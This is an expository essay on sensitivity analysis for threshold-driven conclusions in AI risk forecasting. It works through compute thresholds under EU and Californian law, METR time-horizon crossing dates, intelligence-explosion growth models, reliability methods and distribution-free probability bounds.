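# Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold-Driven Conclusions in AI Risk Forecasts

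## What a threshold-driven conclusion is

A threshold-driven conclusion is one that holds only if a quantity lies on one side of a stated value. Many forecasts about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) end in such conclusions, for example that a training run exceeds a legal limit, or that AI systems reach a certain level of skill by a certain year. Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a model's outputs depend on its inputs. Engineers, hydrologists and economists use it to find out which of their assumptions determine a result, and it is particularly useful for forecasts of this kind.

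Suppose a law applies to AI models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a company's next model is forecast to need 1.1 × 10^26. The forecast is the product of four inputs, as in one of the two methods in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025): the number of chips, the time they run, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they reach in practice. If 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second run for 2.75 million seconds (about 32 days) at 40% of peak, the product is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. If they reach only 36% of peak, a tenth less, the product is 0.99 × 10^26 and the law does not apply. The estimate has hardly changed, and an engineer planning the power supply could work with either figure, but the answer to the legal question has reversed.

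Errors of that size are ordinary. The Commission asks providers to estimate training compute to within 30%, so a company whose estimate is 10% above a threshold can meet that standard even if its true compute is below the threshold.

### Models, inputs and flips

In sensitivity analysis, a model is the forecaster's set of equations or computer program. (The systems whose future it describes are called AI models or AI systems below.) *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis*, by Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues, defines inputs broadly to include numerical parameters, starting conditions, assumptions, constraints and the choice of model structure. The output is the model's result, here 1.1 × 10^26 operations, and the threshold is the value someone compares it with.

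The comparison produces a second, much cruder output, an indicator that equals 1 when the quantity passes the threshold and 0 when it does not. When the original output falls by 10%, from 1.1 × 10^26 to 0.99 × 10^26, the indicator drops from 1 to 0. The indicator stays at 1 for the far larger change from 1.1 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^26.

A flip occurs when a change in inputs or assumptions reverses a threshold-driven conclusion, and the flip boundary is the set of input values at which the reversal happens. In the example, the boundary lies at 36.4% of peak speed if the other three inputs keep their values. With 105,000 chips instead of 100,000, it lies at 34.6%. The boundary is therefore a surface in the space of all four inputs, and a statement such as "the answer changes below 36.4%" is true only for specific values of the other three.

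The margin is the distance between the forecast quantity and its threshold. Here it is 10%, or 0.041 in base-10 logarithms. Logarithms suit a forecast that multiplies its inputs, because a given percentage error in any input takes up the same share of the margin. The margin is only informative when compared with the likely size of the forecast's errors. If one standard deviation of error is about 30%, a forecast of 1.1 × 10^26 is 0.36 standard deviations above the threshold. With the same error, a forecast of 2 × 10^26 is 2.6 standard deviations above it, and only a very unusual error would reverse the conclusion.

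### Changing one input, or all of them

Monte Carlo simulation is the standard way to find how such errors combine. The analyst states a probability distribution for each uncertain input, picks one value at random from each distribution, runs the model, records the output, and repeats this thousands of times. The average of an indicator output over all these runs, or draws, is the share of draws that pass the threshold. MUCM's *Discussion*, part of an online toolkit on uncertainty in computer models, calls this share the exceedance probability. If the errors in the example follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, about 64% of draws are above 10^26. For the forecast of 2 × 10^26, the share is 99.6%.

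If a share p of the draws is above the threshold, the variance of the indicator is p(1 − p). This is 0.23 at 64% and 0.004 at 99.6%, and it peaks at 0.25 when half the draws pass. So two forecasts can be equally precise about the number of operations, yet the answer to the yes-or-no question can be almost certain in one and almost as uncertain as possible in the other.

Modellers often confuse two uses of such a simulation. An uncertainty analysis measures how uncertain a prediction is, while a sensitivity analysis identifies which inputs are responsible for that uncertainty. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) reviews highly cited work across many disciplines and criticises this confusion. Its more serious criticism is that many analyses never test most of the combinations of inputs that their own ranges allow.

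The cause is the habit of changing one input at a time. The modeller holds every input at its central value, moves one up and down, and returns it to the centre before moving the next. Any change in the output must then come from the input that moved, which is the method's appeal. But the modeller never tests a case in which two inputs are off together. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* introduced a geometric proof of how much this leaves out, and Saltelli and colleagues repeat the argument. Picture the possible values of three inputs as a cube. Moving one input at a time from the centre produces points in the middle of the faces and none near the corners, and all of them lie within the sphere that just fits inside the cube. That sphere fills about half the cube. With ten inputs, the corresponding sphere fills less than 0.25% of the space, and the rest goes unexplored.

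A threshold-driven conclusion often flips when several inputs take extreme values together. Suppose the threshold is 10^26, the forecast is 1.3 × 10^26, and three of the inputs multiplied to produce it might each need to be lowered by 10%. Lowering any one of them gives 1.17 × 10^26, so an analyst who tests them one at a time will report that the conclusion is robust. Lowering two gives 1.05 × 10^26, and lowering all three gives 0.95 × 10^26, which is below the threshold.

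Saltelli and colleagues allow an exception for models that are provably linear. The exception covers a forecast of the number of training operations, because the logarithm of that number is a sum to which each input contributes separately. It does not cover the indicator, which records whether the forecast crosses the threshold, because whether a 10% error in one input changes that answer depends on how close the other inputs have already brought the forecast to the threshold.

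### Where a threshold can sit

Some thresholds are lines that somebody has drawn on a smooth output. The clearest case is a compute threshold, which a law or an analyst sets in training operations (FLOP). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes the number of operations as a proxy for an AI model's capabilities and potential risks. The EU's AI Act has a threshold at 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 has one at 10^26 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Nothing special happens inside a model at 10^26 operations, so training runs of 0.99 × 10^26 and 1.1 × 10^26 should produce systems that are hard to tell apart, even though the developer's legal position changes between them.

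A conclusion can also flip because the threshold moves or because the rules for what counts towards it change. The Californian total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a forecaster who counts only the original training run may get the wrong answer even with an accurate estimate of that run. Forecasts of how many AI models will pass a threshold add up many indicator outputs, one for each model. For example, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives 90% intervals of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028.

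A capability threshold is a set level of what an AI system can do, such as the level of skill at which a developer has promised stronger safeguards. Here too the underlying quantity may be smooth. One common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs for it, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites measurements by the evaluation organisation METR in which the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. A tenfold rise takes about 3.3 doublings, which is 435 days at the central rate, 355 at the fast end and 535 at the slow end. The conclusion "tenfold within 500 days" therefore holds at the central estimate but fails at the slow end, even though the horizon grows fast across the whole interval.

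Other thresholds are critical values in a model's equations, which behave differently above and below them. The main example in AI forecasting concerns a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress while hardware and the number of human researchers stay fixed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* starts from AI systems that can do all of AI research, and argues that software improvements alone could then plausibly lead to further improvements faster and faster. Whether they do depends on the returns ratio, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

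The critical value is 1, and the reason is visible in an equation that Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* takes from the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

A is the efficiency of the software, E is the research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort rises in proportion to efficiency, so A can replace E and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). The growth rate then rises with A if r = λ/β is greater than 1. If r is less than 1, each improvement adds less research effort than the next one requires, and growth slows. If r equals 1, the growth rate stays constant.

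Legislatures can't move this threshold, and crossing it leads to a different kind of future, because any r above 1 in the equation takes A to infinity in finite time. When r is close to 1, however, the two futures diverge slowly. With β at 0.5, growth is 41% faster after ten doublings of efficiency if r is 1.1, and 29% slower if r is 0.9. A forecast for the next few doublings could still hold if r crossed 1 and reversed the conclusion about an explosion. A small change in an estimate can push a returns ratio across 1. Tadepalli, whose model has two such ratios that must both exceed 1, puts the lower one at 1.07, and a 7% drop in the estimated rate of efficiency progress is enough to bring it below 1.

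Definitions can also contain thresholds. Two forecasters may agree about every task that AI systems will be able to do in 2030 and still disagree about whether general AI will exist by then, because one requires only that a system do all desk work and the other also requires that it be able to repair a boiler. Legal definitions can have the same effect, with an explicit number as the threshold. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. Two separate incidents with 30 injured each would not meet the casualty test. The EU's definition of "high-impact capabilities", which Erben and colleagues summarize as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, contains a threshold that rises with the frontier, so an AI model can drop below it without changing.

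An analyst can treat a definition as one more input and run the forecast under each alternative. Sometimes the choice of definition doesn't affect the conclusion. In Tadepalli's model, for example, an explosion defined as sustained acceleration requires exactly the same conditions as one defined as infinite technology in finite time.

### Three questions about a flip

Razavi and colleagues advise analysts to decide what they want to know before choosing a method, because different methods can give conflicting results for the same problem. For a threshold-driven conclusion, analysts need to know which inputs determine it, at what input values it flips, and how far they can trust it when the input distributions are guesses.

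Knowing which inputs decide the conclusion mainly helps with planning research. The usual tool is sensitivity indices, which attribute the indicator's variance to the inputs. An input with a very small index is hardly worth studying further, but MUCM points out that one with a large index may also be a poor target if it would cost too much to measure.

None of this shows where the conclusion changes. In *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures*, Raguet and Marrel (2018) distinguish finding the factors that contribute most to an outcome from finding which values of those factors bring it about. An analyst could establish that the share of peak speed matters more than anything else in the opening example and still not know that the answer changes at 36.4%. Engineers who study structural failure have long worked on the second task. Some of their methods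 search for the most probable point of failure and approximate the boundary around it, which works well when the boundary has a simple shape but less well otherwise.

Trust is the hardest of the three, because the other two answers take the input distributions as given. Those distributions usually come from expert judgement. MUCM notes that it is difficult to turn such judgement into a joint distribution for several quantities, and that analysts commonly assume the inputs are independent to make the task manageable. Saltelli and colleagues also report that modellers may "massage" the input uncertainties until the output falls in a more desirable zone, and they want auditors to check for ranges that are too wide as well as too narrow.

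The choice of spread can greatly change the share of draws above the threshold, even when the central estimate stays the same. For the forecast of 1.1 × 10^26, that share is 84% with a standard deviation of 10%, 64% with one of 30%, and 55% with one of a factor of two. Tadepalli ran 200,000 draws and found an explosion in 49% of them, but warned that this is only the share of draws from distributions chosen to span the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion. Running more draws would make the 49% more precise but would not turn it into that probability.

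## Mathematical analysis of where a conclusion flips

When a forecast comes from a formula, an analyst can often find its flip boundary with algebra, before drawing any samples. The simplest method, break-even analysis, sets the output equal to the threshold and solves for one input while holding the others at their central values. The 36.4% of peak speed in the opening example is a break-even value. The method also works when the output is a date, as it is in many forecasts of AI capability.

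### The crossing date

Suppose a quantity now has the value H, grows at a constant rate g, and matters once it reaches a threshold K. After a time t its value is H · e^(gt). Setting that equal to K and taking logarithms gives the time until the crossing:

T = ln(K / H) / g

The doubling time d is ln 2 / g, so T also equals d times log2(K / H), the number of doublings left.

If the threshold is twice as high as estimated, or the present value half as high, the crossing comes one doubling time later, whether it was months or decades away. A 10% error in the doubling time moves the crossing by 10% of the whole wait, so the same percentage error has a larger effect when the crossing is further off. If T is the time until the crossing, K the threshold, H the present value and g the exponential growth rate, then ∂T/∂ln K = 1/g, ∂T/∂ln H = −1/g and ∂T/∂ln g = −T.

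Take the claim that AI systems will reach a time horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, by the end of 2027. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, as 12 hours. From 12 to 167 hours is 3.8 doublings. How long each one takes depends on the years and the tasks behind the trend. In January METR (2026) published doubling times for three periods and compared them with those from its previous, smaller set of tasks. Counting 3.8 doublings from early February 2026 gives these crossing dates:

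| Trend fitted to models since | Previous set of 170 tasks | Newer set of 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days: February 2028 | 196 days: February 2028 |
| 2023 | 165 days: October 2027 | 131 days: June 2027 |
| 2024 | 109 days: March 2027 | 89 days: January 2027 |

Only the trend since 2019 misses the deadline. The claim requires 3.8 doublings in the 694 days between the release of Opus 4.6 and the end of 2027, so it flips at a doubling time of about 183 days. METR's 95% interval for the trend since 2023 is 107 to 161 days with the newer tasks, which is entirely below that break-even value. With the previous tasks, the interval was 129 to 211 days, which includes it. Changing the tasks was enough to make a doubtful claim look fairly secure, on much the same AI models. METR thinks the newer tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which would mean that the quantity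 it measures has shifted a little.

The starting value is much less certain than the rate. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because, as Lee points out, the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few to show where its ability ends. From 5 hours, 5.1 doublings remain and the break-even doubling time drops to 137 days. From 66 hours, only 1.3 remain and a doubling time of 500 days would be fast enough. At 131 days per doubling, the claim still holds with a start of 5 hours, but only by a month. With a start of 12 hours, it holds at a doubling time of 161 days. With a start of 5 hours and a doubling time of 161 days, the crossing moves to the end of April 2028 and the claim fails.

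Counting from a single recent measurement is also risky. Opus 4.6 scored above the earlier trend line, and if part of its score was luck, every crossing date counted from it is too early. Counting from the fitted line would reduce this error.

METR has since changed its tasks again, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time on the original chart as four months, which puts the crossing in May 2027. It also says that METR added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of the open-ended tasks, AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. A time horizon that gave much weight to such work would start well below 12 hours and might double at a different pace.

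The formula assumes constant growth. If growth varies, the crossing happens when total growth since the start reaches ln(K / H), so the break-even value of 183 days applies to the average rate over the whole period. A horizon that doubled every 89 days for the first 200 days could slow to doubling every 318 days and still reach 167 hours in time.

Evidence on whether growth has been constant is mixed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in extracts published in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, estimates that scores for Anthropic's models on an index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the doubling time for time horizons had shortened by the same factor, from 131 days to 69, the crossing would already have happened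 in October 2026. But the index and the time horizon are different measures, and outsiders can't check much of the assessment, since METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data on its own research work to argue that the length of tasks its systems can complete with 80% success rose far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. Real research is messier than tasks that a program can score, so a forecaster could accept both findings and give different answers for the two kinds of work.

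Derivatives are reliable only for small changes. Lu (2025), in *The Race to Efficiency*, models how long training loss, a measure of an AI model's prediction error, takes to fall to a set fraction of its initial value. Loss falls as a small power of accumulated compute, and the efficiency of computing doubles γ times a year. Lu reports that, with γ = 2, doubling the compute baseline moves the date for one target from 5.06 to 5.78 years. The extra 0.72 years is the derivative, 1/(γ ln 2), multiplied by the whole change. Solving the same equation exactly adds only one doubling time, or half a year, which gives 5.56 years. If the deadline were 5.67 years, the conclusion that the target is reached in time would flip under the approximation but not under the exact solution.

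The exponent κ matters more than the baseline in that model. For a target of 68% of the initial loss and Lu's κ of 0.048, the equation gives 6.0 years. Lowering κ by 10% raises this to 6.7 years, which is a longer delay than doubling the baseline causes.

### Distance to the boundary in standard deviations

The first-order reliability method, from structural engineering, estimates how likely a flip is when several inputs are off together, which a list of break-even values doesn't show. The analyst rescales each uncertain input so that its central value is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, points farther from the centre represent less likely combinations of errors. The analyst then finds the point on the flip boundary nearest the centre, which is the most likely combination that reverses the conclusion. Its distance from the centre,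 b, is the margin in standard deviations. Replacing the boundary with a flat one tangent to it at that point gives an estimated flip probability of Φ(−b), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose the central forecast for a training run is twice a compute threshold, and the forecast is the product of two independent factors. The logarithms of these factors have standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.36, so typical errors are factors of about 1.8 and 1.4. Because the logarithms add, the boundary where the conclusion flips is flat in the logarithms of the two factors. The logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of √(0.6² + 0.36²) = 0.70, and the threshold is ln 2 = 0.69 below the central forecast on the log scale. The margin is therefore 0.99 standard deviations, and about 16% of draws fall below the threshold.

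At the nearest flip, the two factors share the shortfall of 0.69 in proportion to their variances. The logarithm of the first falls by 0.51 and that of the second by 0.18, which multiplies the factors by about 0.60 and 0.83. An analyst who changed only one factor at a time would have to halve it to flip the conclusion, an error of 1.2 standard deviations in the first factor or 1.9 in the second, and would think the conclusion more robust than it is. The first factor also accounts for 74% of the variance, so reducing uncertainty about it will do more to show whether the conclusion holds.

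The result depends on whether the two errors are independent. If they have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both depend on the same guess about a company's budget, the margin shrinks to 0.83 standard deviations and the share of flips rises to about 20%.

The method also applies to the claim about 167 hours. The calculation here sets the standard deviations from the unfavourable half of each confidence interval and treats the errors as independent. The nearest flip is then a starting horizon of 6.3 hours with a doubling time of 147 days. It is 1.8 standard deviations away, which suggests that the claim fails in about 4% of cases. That figure understates the chance of failure, because METR's intervals cover uncertainty in the trend over a chosen period but not uncertainty about which period to choose. An analyst who prefers the trend since 2019 gets a crossing in 2028 without any unusual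 error.

The flat approximation can fail badly when the boundary is curved. For example, a conclusion might hold only while two standardised errors stay inside a circle of radius 2. The nearest boundary point is two standard deviations away, so the approximation predicts a flip in 2.3% of draws. The true share is 13.5%, because a draw can leave the circle in any direction. With ten inputs and a sphere of the same radius, the true share is 95%.

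A similar error occurs when a conclusion has two separate boundaries and the analysis counts only the nearest. Suppose a forecast says that a training run will be above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations but below California's 10^26. A run of 3.2 × 10^25 is midway between them on the logarithmic scale, and with the same standard deviation of 0.70 it is 1.6 standard deviations from each. About 5% of draws cross each boundary, so counting only one misses half of the 10% that flip the conclusion. Conclusions with several conditions also have corners in their boundaries, as in Tadepalli's model, where two returns ratios must both exceed 1. An analyst can guard against these errors by starting the search from several places and comparing the answer with a few thousand random draws.

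### Thresholds inside the dynamics

In the examples so far, the quantity passes smoothly through its threshold. In a feedback model, the boundary can instead be a value of an exponent in the growth law. If AI systems do all the research, the growth equation of the previous section becomes

dA/dt = c · A^(1+ε), with ε = λ − β

and ε is positive exactly when the returns ratio r is above 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that progress keeps accelerating only for as long as r stays above 1.

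Dividing both sides by A^(1+ε) and integrating from the starting value A₀ gives

A(t) = (A₀^(−ε) − ε · c · t)^(−1/ε)

When ε is positive, the expression in brackets shrinks to zero, and A becomes infinite, at the blow-up date

T* = 1 / (ε · g₀)

where g₀ = c · A₀^ε is the growth rate at the start. Halving ε doubles the wait, and as ε falls to 0 the blow-up date goes to infinity. At ε = 0 growth is exponential, and below 0 it is slower still.

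The equation also gives the time to reach any finite multiple M of the starting value, which is (1 − M^(−ε)) / (ε · g₀). As ε approaches 0, this becomes the crossing-date formula, ln M / g₀. The table uses an initial growth rate of ln 2 / 4.5 per month. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rate, with an ε of 0.39 from the central estimates of Chan and colleagues (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01).

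| ε | Months to a thousandfold gain | Months to blow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 15.5 | 16.6 |
| 0.10 | 32.4 | 64.9 |
| 0.01 | 43.3 | 649 |
| 0 | 44.8 | never |
| −0.01 | 46.4 | never |
| −0.10 | 64.6 | never |

Changing ε from 0.01 to −0.01 eliminates the eventual blow-up but moves the date of a thousandfold gain by only three months. The value of ε at which a conclusion flips therefore depends on how the conclusion is worded. "A thousandfold gain within four years" flips at about −0.02, "a blow-up at some date" at 0, and "a blow-up within four years" at 0.135.

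Small percentage errors in λ and β become large percentage errors in ε, because ε is the difference between them. If λ is 10% lower than 1.40, ε drops from 0.39 to 0.25 and the blow-up moves from 16.6 months to 26. If λ is 20% lower, the blow-up moves to 59 months, and if λ is 28% lower, it never happens. If λ is 10% higher, the blow-up moves only to about 12 months.

The phrase "a doubling time of 4.5 months" is ambiguous in this model. Li and colleagues take it to mean that the initial growth rate is ln 2 / 4.5 per month. If it instead means that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the blow-up comes at 19.0 months. If it means that the initial growth rate is 1/4.5 per month, the blow-up comes at 11.5 months. The claim "within 18 months" is therefore true under some readings and false under others, although the exponent is the same in all of them.

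Nobody expects capability to become infinite, and Li and colleagues note that Chan and colleagues treat the blow-up as the point where the model breaks down. Chan and colleagues also list frictions that could slow progress before then, including shortages of compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that take months. The blow-up date is best read as an upper limit on how long the equation could hold.

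Thresholds of this kind can also make the inputs harder to estimate. Beer, Kuehn and Piazzola (2026), in *The Role of Bifurcations in Parameter Estimation*, studied a model of vegetation in dry regions with a rainfall parameter a and a plant death rate m. When a is below 2m, only desert can persist. Above 2m, the model also has a stable state with plants, and the initial amounts of water and vegetation determine which state it reaches. For m = 0.45 the boundary is at a rainfall of 0.90, and an error of up to 10% in m can put it anywhere between 0.81 and 0.99. Beer and colleagues tried to recover both parameters from noisy artificial data generated by the model. They could not do so reliably where there were two stable states, and they found that data from before the system settled were important for success. The AI growth equation has no settled states, so the result applies only loosely.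 For a growing system, the corresponding difficulty is telling from the record so far whether growth is speeding up.

### Progress in random steps

Li and colleagues study that problem by replacing smooth growth with separate improvements. Each improvement multiplies A by 1 + h and arrives after a random wait, at an average rate proportional to A^ε. If ε is positive, each expected wait is q = (1 + h)^(−ε) times the last. Since q is less than 1, the expected waits form a geometric series with a finite sum. If ε is zero or negative, the expected waits never shrink and their sum is infinite. Randomness therefore doesn't change the threshold in this model, where an explosion is certain when r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, even if the improvements vary randomly in size.

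The date, however, becomes uncertain, and larger steps make it more so. With ε at 0.39 and the same initial growth rate, the explosion comes between 15.5 and 17.9 months in 90% of cases if each step raises capability by 1%, between 9.7 and 31.9 months if each step doubles it, and between 6.9 and 57.0 months if each step multiplies it by ten. The chance of an explosion within a year is practically zero for 1% steps, 14% for doublings and 20% for tenfold steps.

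Waiting for more data doesn't narrow this range in relative terms, because after each step the remaining time has the same distribution on a shorter scale. Li and colleagues consider someone who needs twelve months to prepare a response and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time. With doubling-sized steps, that person has to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. In their example it is 4.5 months, which is already too late for a 95% chance.

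So far ε has been a known number. Suppose instead that it is uncertain, with a probability density π(0) at zero that is greater than zero, as in any smooth distribution that spans the critical value. In the smooth equation the wait is longer than t only if ε is between 0 and 1/(g₀t). For large t this interval is so narrow that its probability is about π(0)/(g₀t). Among the cases that do explode, the chance of waiting longer than t is therefore

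P(wait > t, given ε > 0) ≈ π(0) / (g₀ · P(ε > 0) · t)

Li and colleagues prove that the same limit holds with random steps. A tail that shrinks only as 1/t makes the average wait infinite, even though every case in the average explodes at a finite date.

They illustrate this with a distribution for r whose 90% interval is 0.727 to 2.094. The probability that r exceeds 1 is 74%. Among those cases the median wait is 17.3 months, but 15% take more than five years and 7.4% more than ten. Doubling the time roughly halves the share still waiting. The mean explosion date in a Monte Carlo simulation of this model would never settle, however many draws went into it, because every so often a draw with ε just above zero would push it up again. Medians and the share of draws that explode before a stated date do settle. On these figures about 63% of all draws explode within five years and 69% within ten,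 compared with 74% eventually.

How soon could an observer tell that growth is accelerating? Li and colleagues set up a test that is as easy as possible. The observer sees every improvement, knows the initial rate at which improvements arrive, and has to choose between two hypotheses. Either the rate is constant, or its logarithm rises by a known amount ℓ = ε · ln(1 + h) with each improvement. After k improvements the two hypotheses differ by kℓ in the logarithm of the rate. The evidence grows with the sum of the squares of these differences, which is roughly ℓ²n³/3 after n improvements. For small ℓ, both kinds of error have a probability of α when

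n = (12 · z² / ℓ²)^(1/3)

where z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability α. For a 5% error rate z is 1.645, and the formula becomes n = 3.19 · ℓ^(−2/3).

With steps of 1% and ε at 0.39, ℓ is 0.0039 and the formula gives 129 improvements. Li and colleagues' exact calculation gives 130. These take 6.6 months on average, leaving about ten months before the explosion. When each step is a doubling, ℓ is 0.27, the formula gives 7.6, and the exact number is 9. The nine doublings take 17.3 months on average, leaving only 1.7 months.

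The test gets much harder near the critical exponent. If ε is 0.039 instead of 0.39, the formula requires about 36 doublings, which would take almost nine years at the same initial pace. The data needed to tell whether ε is positive therefore accumulate most slowly when ε is near zero, where a small error in its estimate reverses the conclusion.

A real observer would be worse off. If the initial rate is unknown, Li and colleagues expect the test to need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though they haven't proved it. If ℓ could be any positive number, no test with a fixed number of observations can guarantee a low error rate, because a small enough ℓ can't be distinguished from zero. It also isn't clear what counts as one improvement. Li and colleagues point to the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, three of which it withdrew a day later because of a sign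 error. The speed-up at Anthropic since October 2025 doesn't pass such a test. METR attributes most of it to AI, but while AI is still taking over more of the research, growth can speed up even if r is below 1.

Li and colleagues describe their numbers as illustrations, not forecasts. In their model, improvements are independent and always positive, the exponent never changes, compute and data are unlimited, and the step size h does not correspond directly to anything measured. The threshold also depends on the model's specification. If each improvement must wait a fixed time before it helps with research, A stays finite at every date, however large r is and however short the delay. With a three-month delay and an r of 1.386, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so A still grows far faster than exponentially. Adding any delay therefore reverses a forecast of a blow-up,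 but it may shift the forecast date of a thousandfold gain by only a few months.

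## Bounds on a conclusion when the input distributions are in doubt

The share of Monte Carlo draws that pass a threshold depends on every distribution the analyst chose, and extra draws can't correct a wrong one. If 60% of draws pass and the forecast errors follow a bell curve, the central forecast is 0.25 standard deviations above the threshold. If the analyst set that forecast half a standard deviation too high, the share should have been 40%.

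Each input distribution contains guesses about its centre, spread and shape, and about how the input varies with the others. An analyst who doubts some of these guesses can drop them and calculate the range of answers that remain possible, which is widest when the analyst assumes least.

### Ranges only

At a minimum, an analyst can supply the lowest and highest possible values of each input, which determine the lowest and highest possible values of the output. The conclusion is certain if both output values are above the threshold, impossible if both are below it, and undecided otherwise.

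Suppose the training run in the opening example uses 95,000 to 105,000 chips for 2.5 to 3.0 million seconds at 35% to 45% of a known peak speed. Multiplying the lowest values gives 0.83 × 10^26 operations, and multiplying the highest gives 1.42 × 10^26. The run is certainly above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but it could be above or below California's 10^26. Two calculations are enough here because the product rises with every input. If the output can both rise and fall as an input increases, its highest and lowest values may occur inside the input ranges, and the analyst has to search for them.

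The result holds for every distribution and every form of dependence, provided that the true values are inside the ranges. However, it has to allow for all the errors being in the same direction. If a forecast multiplies ten inputs and each true value could be up to 10% above or below its estimate, the true product could be 65% lower than the forecast. The conclusion is then certain only if the forecast is at least 2.9 times the threshold. If the errors are instead independent and spread evenly over the same ranges, a forecast of 1.5 times the threshold leaves the true product above the threshold in about 98% of draws. Ranges are therefore best for settling the easy cases before debating which distributions to use.

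### Mean and variance only

An analyst may trust the mean and standard deviation of a forecast, or of its logarithm, without trusting the shape of its distribution. Cantelli's inequality then limits the probability of a flip. If the mean is v standard deviations from the threshold,

P(flip) ≤ 1 / (1 + v²)

*Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel, 2022) gives a short proof. Let Z be the error in the direction of the threshold, measured in standard deviations, with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of (1 + vZ)² is 1 + v². A flip requires Z to be at least v, which makes (1 + vZ)² at least (1 + v²)². Since a square is never negative, this can happen in at most a share 1/(1 + v²) of cases. A larger share would push the average above 1 + v².

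Ion and colleagues also derive tighter bounds for analysts who can assume something about the distribution's shape. The table gives the highest possible flip probability under each assumption, and the last row gives the exact value for a normal distribution.

| Shape of the distribution | Margin of 1 standard deviation | Margin of 2 | Margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Symmetric | 50% | 12.5% | 5.6% |
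| Single peak | 33% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Symmetric with a single peak | 21% | 5.6% | 2.5% |
| Normal | 16% | 2.3% | 0.1% |

Pinelis (2010) points out in *Between Chebyshev and Cantelli* that one distribution reaches Cantelli's limit, so no smaller limit is possible without more information. When the mean is two standard deviations from the threshold, that distribution has a 20% chance of landing exactly on the threshold and an 80% chance of landing half a standard deviation from the mean, on the side away from the threshold. A forecast that mixes two scenarios can resemble this distribution, for instance if a company's funding either continues or collapses. An analyst has to rule out such a split before using the single-peak row.

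To guarantee a flip probability of at most 5%, the margin must be 4.4 standard deviations for a distribution of any shape, 2.8 for one with a single peak and 1.6 for a normal distribution. With the 30% error of the opening example, the forecast must be 3.1, 2.1 or 1.5 times the threshold, respectively. For the forecast of 1.1 × 10^26, Cantelli's inequality limits the flip probability only to 88%, which is too high to be useful. The limit can also be wrong if the mean or variance is wrong, and the inequality can't be applied to a quantity without a finite mean, such as the explosion dates in the model of Li and colleagues.

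### Optimal uncertainty quantification

Cantelli's inequality gives the worst case over all distributions with a given mean and variance. *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues, 2010) generalises this to any kind of partial knowledge. The analyst defines a set of admissible scenarios, each consisting of a possible model and a possible distribution of its inputs, and calculates the lowest and highest probabilities of failure in the set. Suppose a failure probability of up to 5% is acceptable. If the highest probability is at most 5%, the analyst can certify the system as safe. If the lowest is above 5%, the system is unsafe. Otherwise, the information is insufficient to decide.

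Their simplest example asks for the highest probability that a quantity between 0 and 1 with a known mean m is at least a, where a is greater than m. They picture the probability as modelling clay on a seesaw that balances at m. To fit as much clay as possible at or beyond a, one puts it exactly at a, where it has the least leverage, and puts the rest at 0, where it has the most leverage on the other side. The seesaw balances when the share of clay at a is m/a, so this is the highest probability.

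The same reasoning gives a tighter bound for the training run with a range of 0.83 to 1.42 × 10^26. If the analyst also knows that the mean is 1.1 × 10^26, the worst case has 76% of the probability at 10^26 and the rest at the top of the range. The run therefore has at least a 24% chance of being above the threshold, whereas with the ranges alone that chance could have been zero.

In both cases the worst distribution puts all its probability on two points. Owhadi and colleagues prove that a few points per input are enough to find the worst case whenever the analyst's knowledge consists of limits on averages. This makes the problem manageable, because a computer has to search only over the positions and weights of those points.

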